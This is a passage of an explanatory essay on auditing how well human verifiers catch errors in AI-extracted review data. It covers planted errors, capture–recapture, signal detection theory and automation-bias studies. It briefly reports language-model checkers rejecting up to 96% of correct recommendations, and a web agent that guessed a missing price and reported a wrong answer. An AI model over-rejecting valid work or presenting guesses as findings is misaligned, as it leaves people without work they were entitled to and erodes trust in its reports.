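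Seeds also cluster within verifiers, and how much that matters depends on the claim. If the team only wants to know how well its own three people check, it has tested all of them, so the differences between them don't add uncertainty. A researcher who wants to know how well people in general check AI-extracted data has a sample of only three people. With the same *ρ* of 0.1, now between seeds given to the same verifier, 100 seeds provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. The researcher should recruit more people before adding more seeds.

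### Estimating the errors left behind

A review team cares more about the model's own mistakes than about the seeds, and Mills's formula for planted bugs estimates how many remain. The auditor divides the number of real errors the verifiers caught by *d*, the detection rate for seeds, to estimate the total, then subtracts the number caught. This assumes that *r*, the share of real errors they catch, equals *d*.

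Suppose the verifiers catch 80 of 100 seeds and 96 real errors. They presumably caught about 80% of the real errors too, so the estimated total is 96 / 0.8 = 120, which leaves 24 in the dataset. Allowing for chance in both counts, the number left is roughly 10 to 40.

But if the verifiers catch 80% of seeds and only 60% of real errors, the true total is 96 / 0.6 = 160, and 64 errors remain. That is far above the range of 10 to 40, which accounts for chance but not for seeds that are easier to catch than real errors. Planting 1,000 seeds instead of 100 would narrow the range but still centre it on the wrong number.

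The auditor has two weak checks on the assumption. First, she left eight known real errors in the data, and the share of those that the verifiers caught directly measures *r*. But if they caught five, the interval runs from 31% to 86%, which includes both 60% and 80%. Second, her error log gives a separate estimate of the total. It recorded 25 errors in 400 fields, which implies about 100 to 220 errors in the review's 2,400 fields, a range that includes both 120 and 160. A team that repeats its audits can pool these checks until they start to rule out some values.

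Another problem with small audits is that finding one more or one fewer seed can change the estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an example with 20 seeds in a program that has 80 bugs of its own. The person debugging it finds 25 bugs in total, including seeds. If five of them are seeds, the estimate of the program's own bugs is 80, which is correct. With four seeds it is 105, and with six it is 63.

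The mix of error types matters even more for estimating how many errors remain than for the detection rate. Suppose the verifiers who catch 90% of swapped treatment arms and 40% of wrongly blank fields correct 9 real swaps and 36 real blanks. Estimating each type separately gives 10 swaps and 90 blanks, so 55 errors remain, 54 of them blanks. If the auditor had planted equal numbers of each type and used the overall detection rate of 65%, she would have estimated 69 errors in total and only 24 remaining.

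The auditor can get round this by estimating each type separately and adding up the results, or by using the overall rate if she planted the types in their natural proportions, as in the imaginary review. The Air Force report has a worked example of proportional seeding in a program with 1,900 real bugs. Of these, 60% are easy to find, 30% are medium and 10% are hard, and the 100 seeds have the same mix. The debugger finds 40% of the easy bugs, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The estimate still comes out at 1,900, because the debugger misses the seeds in the same proportions. If all 100 seeds had been easy to find, the same debugging would have produced an estimate of 1,378.

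Scores for single error types need their counts beside them. With 12 seeds of a type, a score of 9 gives an interval of 47% to 91% for the true detection rate, which does little to show whether verifiers handle standard errors worse than swapped arms. A score of 0 out of 12 is more useful because it means the true rate is probably below 24%. The team should then re-extract those fields, since the separate method has nothing to scale up and can't estimate how many errors of that type remain.

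### Two readers instead of seeds

A review team can estimate how many errors its extracted data contains without planting any, by having two verifiers check the same data independently. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Researchers at Bell Labs adapted the method to software by having several people inspect the same document independently.

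If one verifier finds *n*₁ of the model's errors, the other finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For example, if the first finds 60, the second finds 50 and 40 of those errors are in common, the estimate is 75. Together they found 70 different errors, so about five remain unfound.

Seeding uses the same calculation, with the auditor in place of one reader. In the earlier example, the 100 errors she planted count as the errors she found. The verifiers found 176 errors, planted and real, including 80 of hers. The formula gives a total of 100 × 176 / 80 = 220 errors, and subtracting the 100 she planted leaves 120 real ones, as before.

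Capture–recapture uses the model's real errors, so the auditor doesn't have to make planted errors realistic, keep an answer key, or remove anything afterwards. But a second person has to check every field independently, at least in a sample of papers. The method also makes its own assumption about difficulty, that all errors are equally hard to find. When some are easier, both readers tend to find those, their lists overlap heavily, and the method underestimates how many errors remain.

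El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the size of this problem by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. In one set of 1,000 simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of spotting an easy defect and an 8% chance of spotting a hard one. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate of the total was correct. When ten of the 30 were hard, the two inspectors together found about 20, and the median estimate was 22. A team relying on that estimate would have thought that about two defects remained, when there were about ten.

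The standard formula also fails when the two inspectors find no defects in common, because it then divides by zero. In simulations where each inspector had only an 18% chance of spotting any given defect, this happened in about a third of cases. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which always gives an answer, though an answer based on a tiny overlap is still poor. In the Air Force report, two people who each find 25 bugs with four in common get an estimate of 156 and a 90% interval of 88 to 328. Results like that explain why Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single numbers.

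With AI-extracted data, both readers also start from the model's value, as in EviStreams, so they will often miss the same errors. This lowers the estimate, as hard defects do. Seeding doesn't depend on two people missing errors independently, because the auditor already knows where the seeds are. It also works when the model is very accurate. If there are only ten real errors in 1,000 fields, two readers who each catch 40% will have one or two in common, and the estimate will be close to a guess. With seeding, the auditor can plant as many errors as she needs.

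The two methods fail for different reasons, so a team that already has two people checking some papers may as well calculate both estimates. A large difference between them would be a reason to extract a few papers from scratch. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both would be too low if some real errors were harder to find than both the seeds and the typical real error.

### Why false alarms belong beside the detection rate

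The false-alarm count exposes a verifier who flags everything, and it also helps explain why a detection rate is high or low. Signal detection theory, used in psychology, combines the detection rate with the false-alarm count to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong values from right ones. Response bias is how readily they flag a value when they aren't sure.

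Both come from the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct values that the verifier flags or changes. The theory assumes that each field gives the verifier some impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for correct values and a second curve, further along, for wrong ones, and that the verifier flags anything above a certain threshold. Let *Z* convert a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *Z*(50%) = 0, *Z*(80%) = 0.84 and *Z*(2%) = −2.05. Sensitivity, which by convention has the symbol *d′* ("d-prime", a different quantity from *d*), is the distance between the two curves:

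*d′* = *Z*(*d*) − *Z*(*f*)

The response bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

*c* = −½ × (*Z*(*d*) + *Z*(*f*))

A *c* above zero means the verifier needs strong evidence before flagging an error, and a *c* below zero means they flag on slight suspicion. Papers differ on the sign convention. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative *c* means a person tends to accept what the AI proposes.

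| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Response bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Flags anything odd | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Checks carefully but skips half the fields | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.58 |

The last two rows need a small correction because *Z*(100%) and *Z*(0%) are infinite. The usual one is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating the rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The table assumes 100 seeds and 100 correct fields.

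The verifier who flags anything odd has a detection rate 15 percentage points higher than the careful one's. But in 1,000 fields with 60 errors, that verifier also flags 188 correct values, compared with 19 for the careful one, and someone has to check each of them against the paper.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a high detection rate can hide false alarms, though its checkers were language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, and caught 99% to 100% of the errors. One of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly behind them. A seeded-error audit without a false-alarm count would have rated that model nearly perfect. The evidence that exposed each error was always on the screen, so we can probably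 learn little from these detection rates about harder tasks. The 4,551 judgments also came from only 19 tasks, and the paper's statistics rightly treat the task, rather than the judgment, as the unit.

Separating sensitivity from threshold can help a team decide what to fix. A verifier with low sensitivity may need clearer field definitions or training on standard errors. One with good sensitivity and a high threshold may be noticing problems and letting them pass, perhaps because the model is usually right. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require before deciding. A field the model has already filled in is such a recommendation.

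But sensitivity and threshold are harder to separate in data extraction than in airport screening, where the screener has to look at every bag. Signal detection theory assumes that the person examines each item. The verifier in the third row is as good at spotting errors as the careful verifier but opens only half the fields, and the formulas give both a lower sensitivity and a higher threshold. An auditor who sees those numbers should ask how the person worked before sending them for training.

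False alarms also add errors if the verifier overwrites correct values instead of flagging them for someone else to review. Suppose the model gets 10 of 1,000 fields wrong and the verifier fixes eight, a detection rate of 80%. If the verifier also wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct values, that adds about ten errors and leaves about 12 wrong fields, up from 10.

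## What happened when people checked AI drafts with planted errors

The three verifiers who caught 76% of the planted errors are hypothetical. Nobody appears to have published a study that plants errors among AI-extracted data in a systematic review and counts how many a human verifier catches. Gartlehner and colleagues measured only the finished datasets in their six reviews. When other researchers deliberately damaged an extraction table, as described earlier, a language model did the checking.

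The closest evidence comes mostly from medicine. Researchers knowingly gave doctors incorrect AI drafts or suggestions and counted how often the doctors corrected them. In most of these experiments, the doctors left roughly a third to four-fifths of the errors uncorrected.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

In many American clinics, patients send questions through an online portal and an AI drafts the doctor's reply. Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, used a simulation to test how well doctors check such drafts. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors. No patient received the replies.

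Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians detected about a third of the errors.

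Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Those physicians had worked on the text, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. Verifiers could similarly tidy the units in one field of a form and miss a wrong figure in the next.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but all 20 worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. The study also planted only four errors, so its results are better evidence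 about those four drafts than about how doctors check in general.

A verifier has a big advantage over these physicians because the paper usually contains the right answer. A physician who suspects a draft has only the patient's message, perhaps the medical record, and their own knowledge. But each physician in this experiment had 18 short replies to read, while each verifier in the imaginary review has 800 fields to check.

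Doctors editing emergency discharge notes did much better against an error that arose naturally. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the drafts and found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

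Five out of six is 83%, but with so few chances the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%, and all six chances involved the same error. The physicians had already written up the patient by hand, so they knew the case before they saw the draft, whereas a verifier usually first sees a study with the model's values already in the form. Invented details are among the easier errors to catch in data extraction too.

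The audit also found six omissions. To see whether these mattered, Song and colleagues checked the handwritten notes, where physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. They concluded that the omitted details probably weren't important. But they checked the edited notes only for the invented passage, so the study doesn't measure how often people fill in something a draft has left out. A review team would most want to know that if its model tends to leave fields blank.

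Editing can also make a good draft worse. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. For correctness, they gave the untouched drafts an average of 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The gap between the untouched and edited drafts is small, and the raters didn't agree closely about correctness. Still, the edits made the notes more concise but somewhat less accurate and less complete.

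### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in medicine is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI system, though the experiment didn't use a real AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

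When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated 46% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the inexperienced 20%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was.

These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if the correct suggestions helped, as they probably did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare the results with reading without AI. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of images correctly on their own, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 24 points and the correct ones raised it by 12.

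Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI in the experiment made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but doesn't use its numbers as an estimate for routine screening. That seems right, though if people miss more errors when errors are rare, the radiologists may have done better in the experiment than they would in practice.

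The label "AI" may matter less than expected. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If the same is true of data extraction, people who check a colleague's work are open to the same bias, and the older practice of having one person extract data and another verify it was less safe than it seemed.

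In the Dratsch experiment, the AI always gave radiologists a rating. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews tested what happens when the AI fails to point something out. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they spotted) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its images included an unusually high number of AI errors. But it is the medical experiment most similar to an AI wrongly marking a field "not reported", and it suggests that a missing answer can mislead people as badly as a wrong one.

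Newer trials use real language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group saw the recommendations as the model wrote them, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

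Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group was which. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those scores cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, which is much better than the radiologists did. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably steeper among those who did. Verifiers can't avoid seeing the model's value the way those participants could avoid consulting ChatGPT.

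The trial shows that physicians trained to question AI output can still be misled by it. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

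Nobody in this trial received error-free advice, so we can't tell how much of the harm from wrong advice the cues undid. If wrong advice lowered performance by about 14 points, as it did in the first trial, the cues undid roughly half of that. A review platform could do something similar by marking the fields where a second and third model disagree with the first. But given the eye-tracking result, verifiers might then look less carefully at the unmarked fields, some of which will contain errors.

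Experiments like these measure only what happens when the AI is wrong, and a team can miss many of an AI's errors and still get better results overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. So a low detection rate in an audit shows how much of the final accuracy depends on the model, but it isn't enough to show that a team should go back to extracting by hand.

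### Checking the work of computer-using agents

Some AI agents click through websites to carry out a request and then report an answer. A person who checks that answer has a task much like a verifier's, because they can compare it with the pages the agent visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent called Magentic-UI, with 12 participants in each. The researchers didn't plant errors because the agent already made many.

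In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." In signal detection terms, that person's threshold was the problem, because they had seen the warning sign.

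The second study measured detection more directly. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished, and they had to decide whether the answer was correct. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Each participant saw three kinds of summary of the agent's work:

| Summary shown with the answer | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
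|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to highlighted screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The percentages for wrong answers appear to rest on 23 judgments each. The 95% interval is 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the checklist, so the ranking could be due to chance. The three summaries also came with different tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. A safer conclusion is that people recognised about half the wrong answers, even though two out of every three of all the answers were wrong.

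Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Others pointed to the evidence they were shown, and one wrote of a wrong answer that they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Some didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same claim. The supporting quotations on an extraction platform may falsely reassure verifiers in the same way.

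In the third study, the researchers combined what they had learned into a new interface. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily fail to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, a team that adopts a better-looking platform and sees its verifiers speed up shouldn't assume that they are catching more errors.

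A catch rate can be hard to interpret without planted errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. Those figures are low partly because the agents also corrected themselves and one another, so the person never had the chance to catch some of the errors. A count of corrections would also miss any errors that nobody noticed.

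Planting errors avoids this, though responses can be hard to score when the work is a document. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted 36 errors into a research paper that an AI agent had written and gave the same faulty paper and code to every participant, all machine-learning researchers. One group could question an AI audit agent, while the other could search the code but use no AI. Participants described the problems they found in their own words, so scoring required written rules for deciding whether a comment matched a planted error. Extraction audits rarely have this difficulty because each planted error is in its own field.

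### Planted errors without AI

People missed planted errors long before language models existed. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned, on average, two of the eight. Most of the reviewers knew they were in a study, but one group didn't.

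Ten years later, Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test to see whether training helps. They sent 607 reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some had taken a short training course in between, which made little difference.

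The reviewers' detection rates of 25% to 33% are about the same as those of the physicians who checked AI drafts. So some of what looks like automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of finding mistakes in finished work, whoever wrote it. But the comparison is loose, because journals ask reviewers whether a paper deserves publication, while a verifier has to make a decision about each field. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest.

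A better baseline would be how well people check data extracted by other people. Gartlehner's error rates for human extraction, quoted earlier, allow a rough estimate. If the underlying studies were comparable, verifiers removed between 29% and 56% of the errors made by a single extractor. The studies weren't really comparable, so this is little more than a guess, but it gives no reason to think that people check one another's extractions much better than they check a machine's.

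### The closest match in a systematic review

The closest test to a seeded-error audit of a review also used natural errors rather than planted ones. Reviewers extract each trial's results, but they also judge whether its methods could have distorted its findings, and rate the risk of bias as low, unclear or high in areas such as allocation concealment. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to make these judgments and had two clinicians verify its output on 24 trials. For each of 161 judgments, a clinician picked out the relevant passage, and the model then gave a rating with a supporting quotation and a short explanation. The clinicians were told to check all of this against the source, revise it where necessary and take responsibility for the final rating.

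Two experienced reviewers had already rated the same trials independently and settled their differences, which gave the researchers an answer key. Because the clinicians chose different passages, the model's output differed a little between them:

| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings by the model | 42 of 161 | 43 of 161 |
| Wrong ratings that the clinician corrected | 13 (31%) | 18 (42%) |
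| Right ratings that the clinician made wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the clinicians corrected a substantial proportion of the errors and introduced none, but the clinicians also left more than half of the errors in place. The final accuracy of 82% to 85% does not show what share of the errors they missed. Their response biases were about 1.6 and 1.4, which means they were reluctant to overrule the model.

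The clinicians did somewhat better where errors matter most. Of the 27 judgments that should have been "high risk", the model got 12 wrong for the first clinician, who corrected five, and 11 wrong for the second, who corrected seven.

Some of the errors that the clinicians left unchanged may be matters of opinion, since the two reviewers who made the answer key initially disagreed on 12 of the 161 judgments. Even if all 12 were among those errors, excluding them would raise the correction rates only to 43% and 58%. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's explanations, which it wrote to support its own ratings, may have influenced the clinicians. The clinicians may also have noticed slightly more errors than they corrected.

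The clinicians had an advantage over most verifiers because they had already searched the trial report for the relevant passage. The first clinician spent 330 minutes searching and 52 minutes verifying, or about 20 seconds per judgment.

Here is how each experiment compares with checking extracted data:

| What people checked | Who checked | Share of items wrong | Share of errors put right | Main difference from data extraction |
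|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 physicians | 22% | About 33% | No paper to check against |
| Mammogram ratings | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | A skilled visual judgment |
| Diagnoses of written cases | 44 physicians | 50%, in one of two groups | About 62% (estimated) | People could ignore the AI |
| Answers from a web agent | 12 people | 67% | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | A few long tasks |
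| Discharge notes | 6 physicians | One invented passage in 50 notes | 5 of 6 | They already knew the cases |
| Risk-of-bias ratings | 2 clinicians | 26% | 31% and 42% | Experts can disagree on the answer |
| Manuscripts, without AI | 221 reviewers | Eight errors in one paper | About 25% | No duty to check every item |

Except on the discharge notes, the AI in these experiments was wrong at least a fifth of the time. Someone checking a current model's output will usually see fewer errors than that.

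The type of field probably matters as much. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when users can check its output easily, such as by looking at one spot on an image, and least when checking takes the same reasoning as doing the work. He calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on data extraction. If he is right, verifiers should do considerably better than the physicians on a sample size that the paper states once, in a table. The experiments would be a better guide to fields where the verifier has to decide which group of patients a number describes, or search twelve pages for a follow-up time that the model marked as missing.

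## Edit rates, time per item and other indirect measures

A seeded-error audit takes a lot of work, but the extraction platform may already record which values each verifier changed, how long they took and which papers they opened. If those records showed how well people check, nobody would need to plant errors.

### What an edit rate leaves open

The edit rate is the share of all the model's values that the verifier changes. Let *q* be the model's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the verifier catches and changes, and *f* the share of correct values that the verifier changes. Then

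edit rate = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

The team sees only the total on the left. Suppose it is 4%, or 40 changed values in 1,000. Very different situations can produce that number:

| Model's error rate *q* | Errors caught *s* | Correct values changed *f* | Wrong values left in 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 8% | 50% | 0% | 40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 160 |
| 2% | 100% | About 2% | 20 |

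In the last row, the verifier fixes all 20 of the model's errors and then replaces 20 correct values with wrong ones.

An edit rate sets a lower limit on the model's error rate. If verifiers changed 4% of fields and every change was right, the model was wrong in at least 4% of fields. The edit rate sets no upper limit, because an error that the verifier misses does not appear in the edit history.

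A team with an error log can estimate the share of errors caught a little more precisely. Suppose again that the verifiers in the imaginary review correct 96 real errors in 2,400 fields, an edit rate of 4%. The log implied about 100 to 220 real errors in the whole review, so the share caught could be between 44% and 94%. Seeding ten errors would give an interval about as wide.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the edit rate falls from 8% to 4% after a team switches models. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% and the verifiers still catch 80% of errors, they now leave 10 wrong values in 1,000 instead of 20. If the error rate is still 10% and the verifiers now catch only 40% of errors, they leave 60.

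Edit rates are better for comparing people who work on the same review, provided that the team assigns papers at random. Each verifier then gets about the same share of wrong values, so a large gap in edit rates probably reflects a difference between the verifiers. That difference could just be that one is fussier about format, since changing "212" to "212 patients" may count as an edit. A verifier who flags doubtful values without changing them will have a low edit rate despite a good detection rate, so the team should count flags too.

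An edit rate of zero is informative if the verifier has checked enough fields. Someone who checks 800 fields from a model with a 1% error rate will see about eight errors. If they catch 80% of errors, the chance that they change nothing is about 1 in 600. A verifier who changed nothing in 800 fields is therefore almost certainly missing most errors, unless the model is much better than the team thinks.

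### Edits to AI-written clinic notes

Hospitals have edit rates from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor measured the share of words that physicians changed and could supply note-by-note figures for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

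The pilot has evidence against concluding that the physician at 1.9% wasn't reading or that the one at 69.3% was very careful. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors and gave 68% of them a perfect score. If those drafts were typical, a physician who read every word would still have had no error to fix in most notes, so an untouched note doesn't show neglect. Physicians also changed something in about 85% of the notes, so they edited many drafts in which they would have found nothing wrong.

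The ear, nose and throat specialists show this most clearly. They gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, more than any other specialty. The edit figure comes from only 21 notes, which may not be among the 26 they rated. Still, it looks as if these physicians were rewriting accurate drafts in their own style. In the formula, *f* was large and *q* was small.

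Counting words also gives the most weight to the longest changes. One draft in the pilot wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, which a physician could fix by deleting a few words. Rewriting the paragraph about the patient's job would raise the edit rate far more. A review team can avoid some of this by counting changed fields instead, but reformatting a date will still count as much as correcting a reversed treatment effect.

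Taylor and colleagues propose watching the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. This is a reasonable warning measure, but the shares would also change if the scribe improved. The team is also checking how well the vendor's figures match the physicians' ratings, but both come from the same physicians. If a physician overlooks an invented symptom, neither the edits nor the ratings will reflect it.

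### How much time a check needs

Time per item seems closer to what a team wants to know, because a verifier who spends longer on a field has more chance of noticing an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses a formula from naval search theory to describe this relationship.

Suppose that a field contains an error and the verifier is looking for it. Divide the search into short steps, and let the chance of finding the error in each step be the length of the step, Δ, divided by a constant, κ. The chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is then (1 − Δ/κ) multiplied by itself *V*/Δ times. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−*V*/κ), so the share of errors found is

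*s* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

The constant κ is the average time a verifier takes to find an error. If κ is one minute, a verifier who spends 30 seconds on each field finds 39% of the errors. A verifier who spends one minute finds 63%, two minutes 86% and four minutes 98%.

The formula assumes that the verifier searches steadily without knowing where to look. This is reasonable for someone reading a 12-page paper to find a follow-up time that the model marked "not reported". It is a poor assumption for a sample size that the paper gives once, in its first table. A verifier who goes straight to that table will see the error in seconds, and another minute of checking won't help. So κ differs between types of field, and an average time per item combines fields with different values of κ.

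Even if the formula were exact, a team would have trouble judging its verifiers by their times, because the right amount of checking depends on the model. Suppose that an error that gets through costs *C* minutes more to put right later than one fixed on the spot. The expected cost of a field is the checking time plus the cost of the errors that survive it:

*V* + *q* × *C* × e^(−*V*/κ)

This is lowest when *V* = κ × ln(*q* × *C*/κ), and the share of fields still wrong is then κ/*C*, whatever the model's error rate. Once the model's error rate falls below κ/*C*, checking costs more time than it saves. With κ at one minute and *C* at 100 minutes, the best a verifier can do is:

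| Model's error rate | Best checking time per field | Errors found | Edit rate | Fields still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 minutes | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 1.6 minutes | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.7 minutes | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | None | 0% | 0% | 1% |

As the model improves, a sensible verifier checks faster, makes fewer corrections and even catches a smaller share of the errors, while the finished data stay just as good.

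A verifier who trusts the model too much produces similar records. Suppose the model gets 5% of fields wrong but the verifier believes it gets 2% wrong. They spend 0.7 minutes on each field and find half the errors, leaving 2.5% of fields wrong. Over the 2,400 fields of the imaginary review, they save about 37 hours of checking but let through 36 extra errors, which take 60 hours to correct later. If the team measures only the hours spent checking, it will see a saving.

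Some evidence suggests that people can work faster but less accurately with AI. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 saves time overall only if someone can catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Either too much trust or low stakes could explain the result, since consultants in an experiment may have had little reason to check. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

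### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo also tested the search model on AI reviewers, which are easier to study than people because the experimenter can set the error rate and log every check. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one seeded error, such as a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's. The reviewer checked figures with a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line.

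In one test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs at each setting. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The search formula, with κ at 3.1 lookups, fits these results slightly better than a straight line. The fit is loose, since the formula predicts 62% for three lookups, but with 25 briefs the difference from the observed 48% could be chance.

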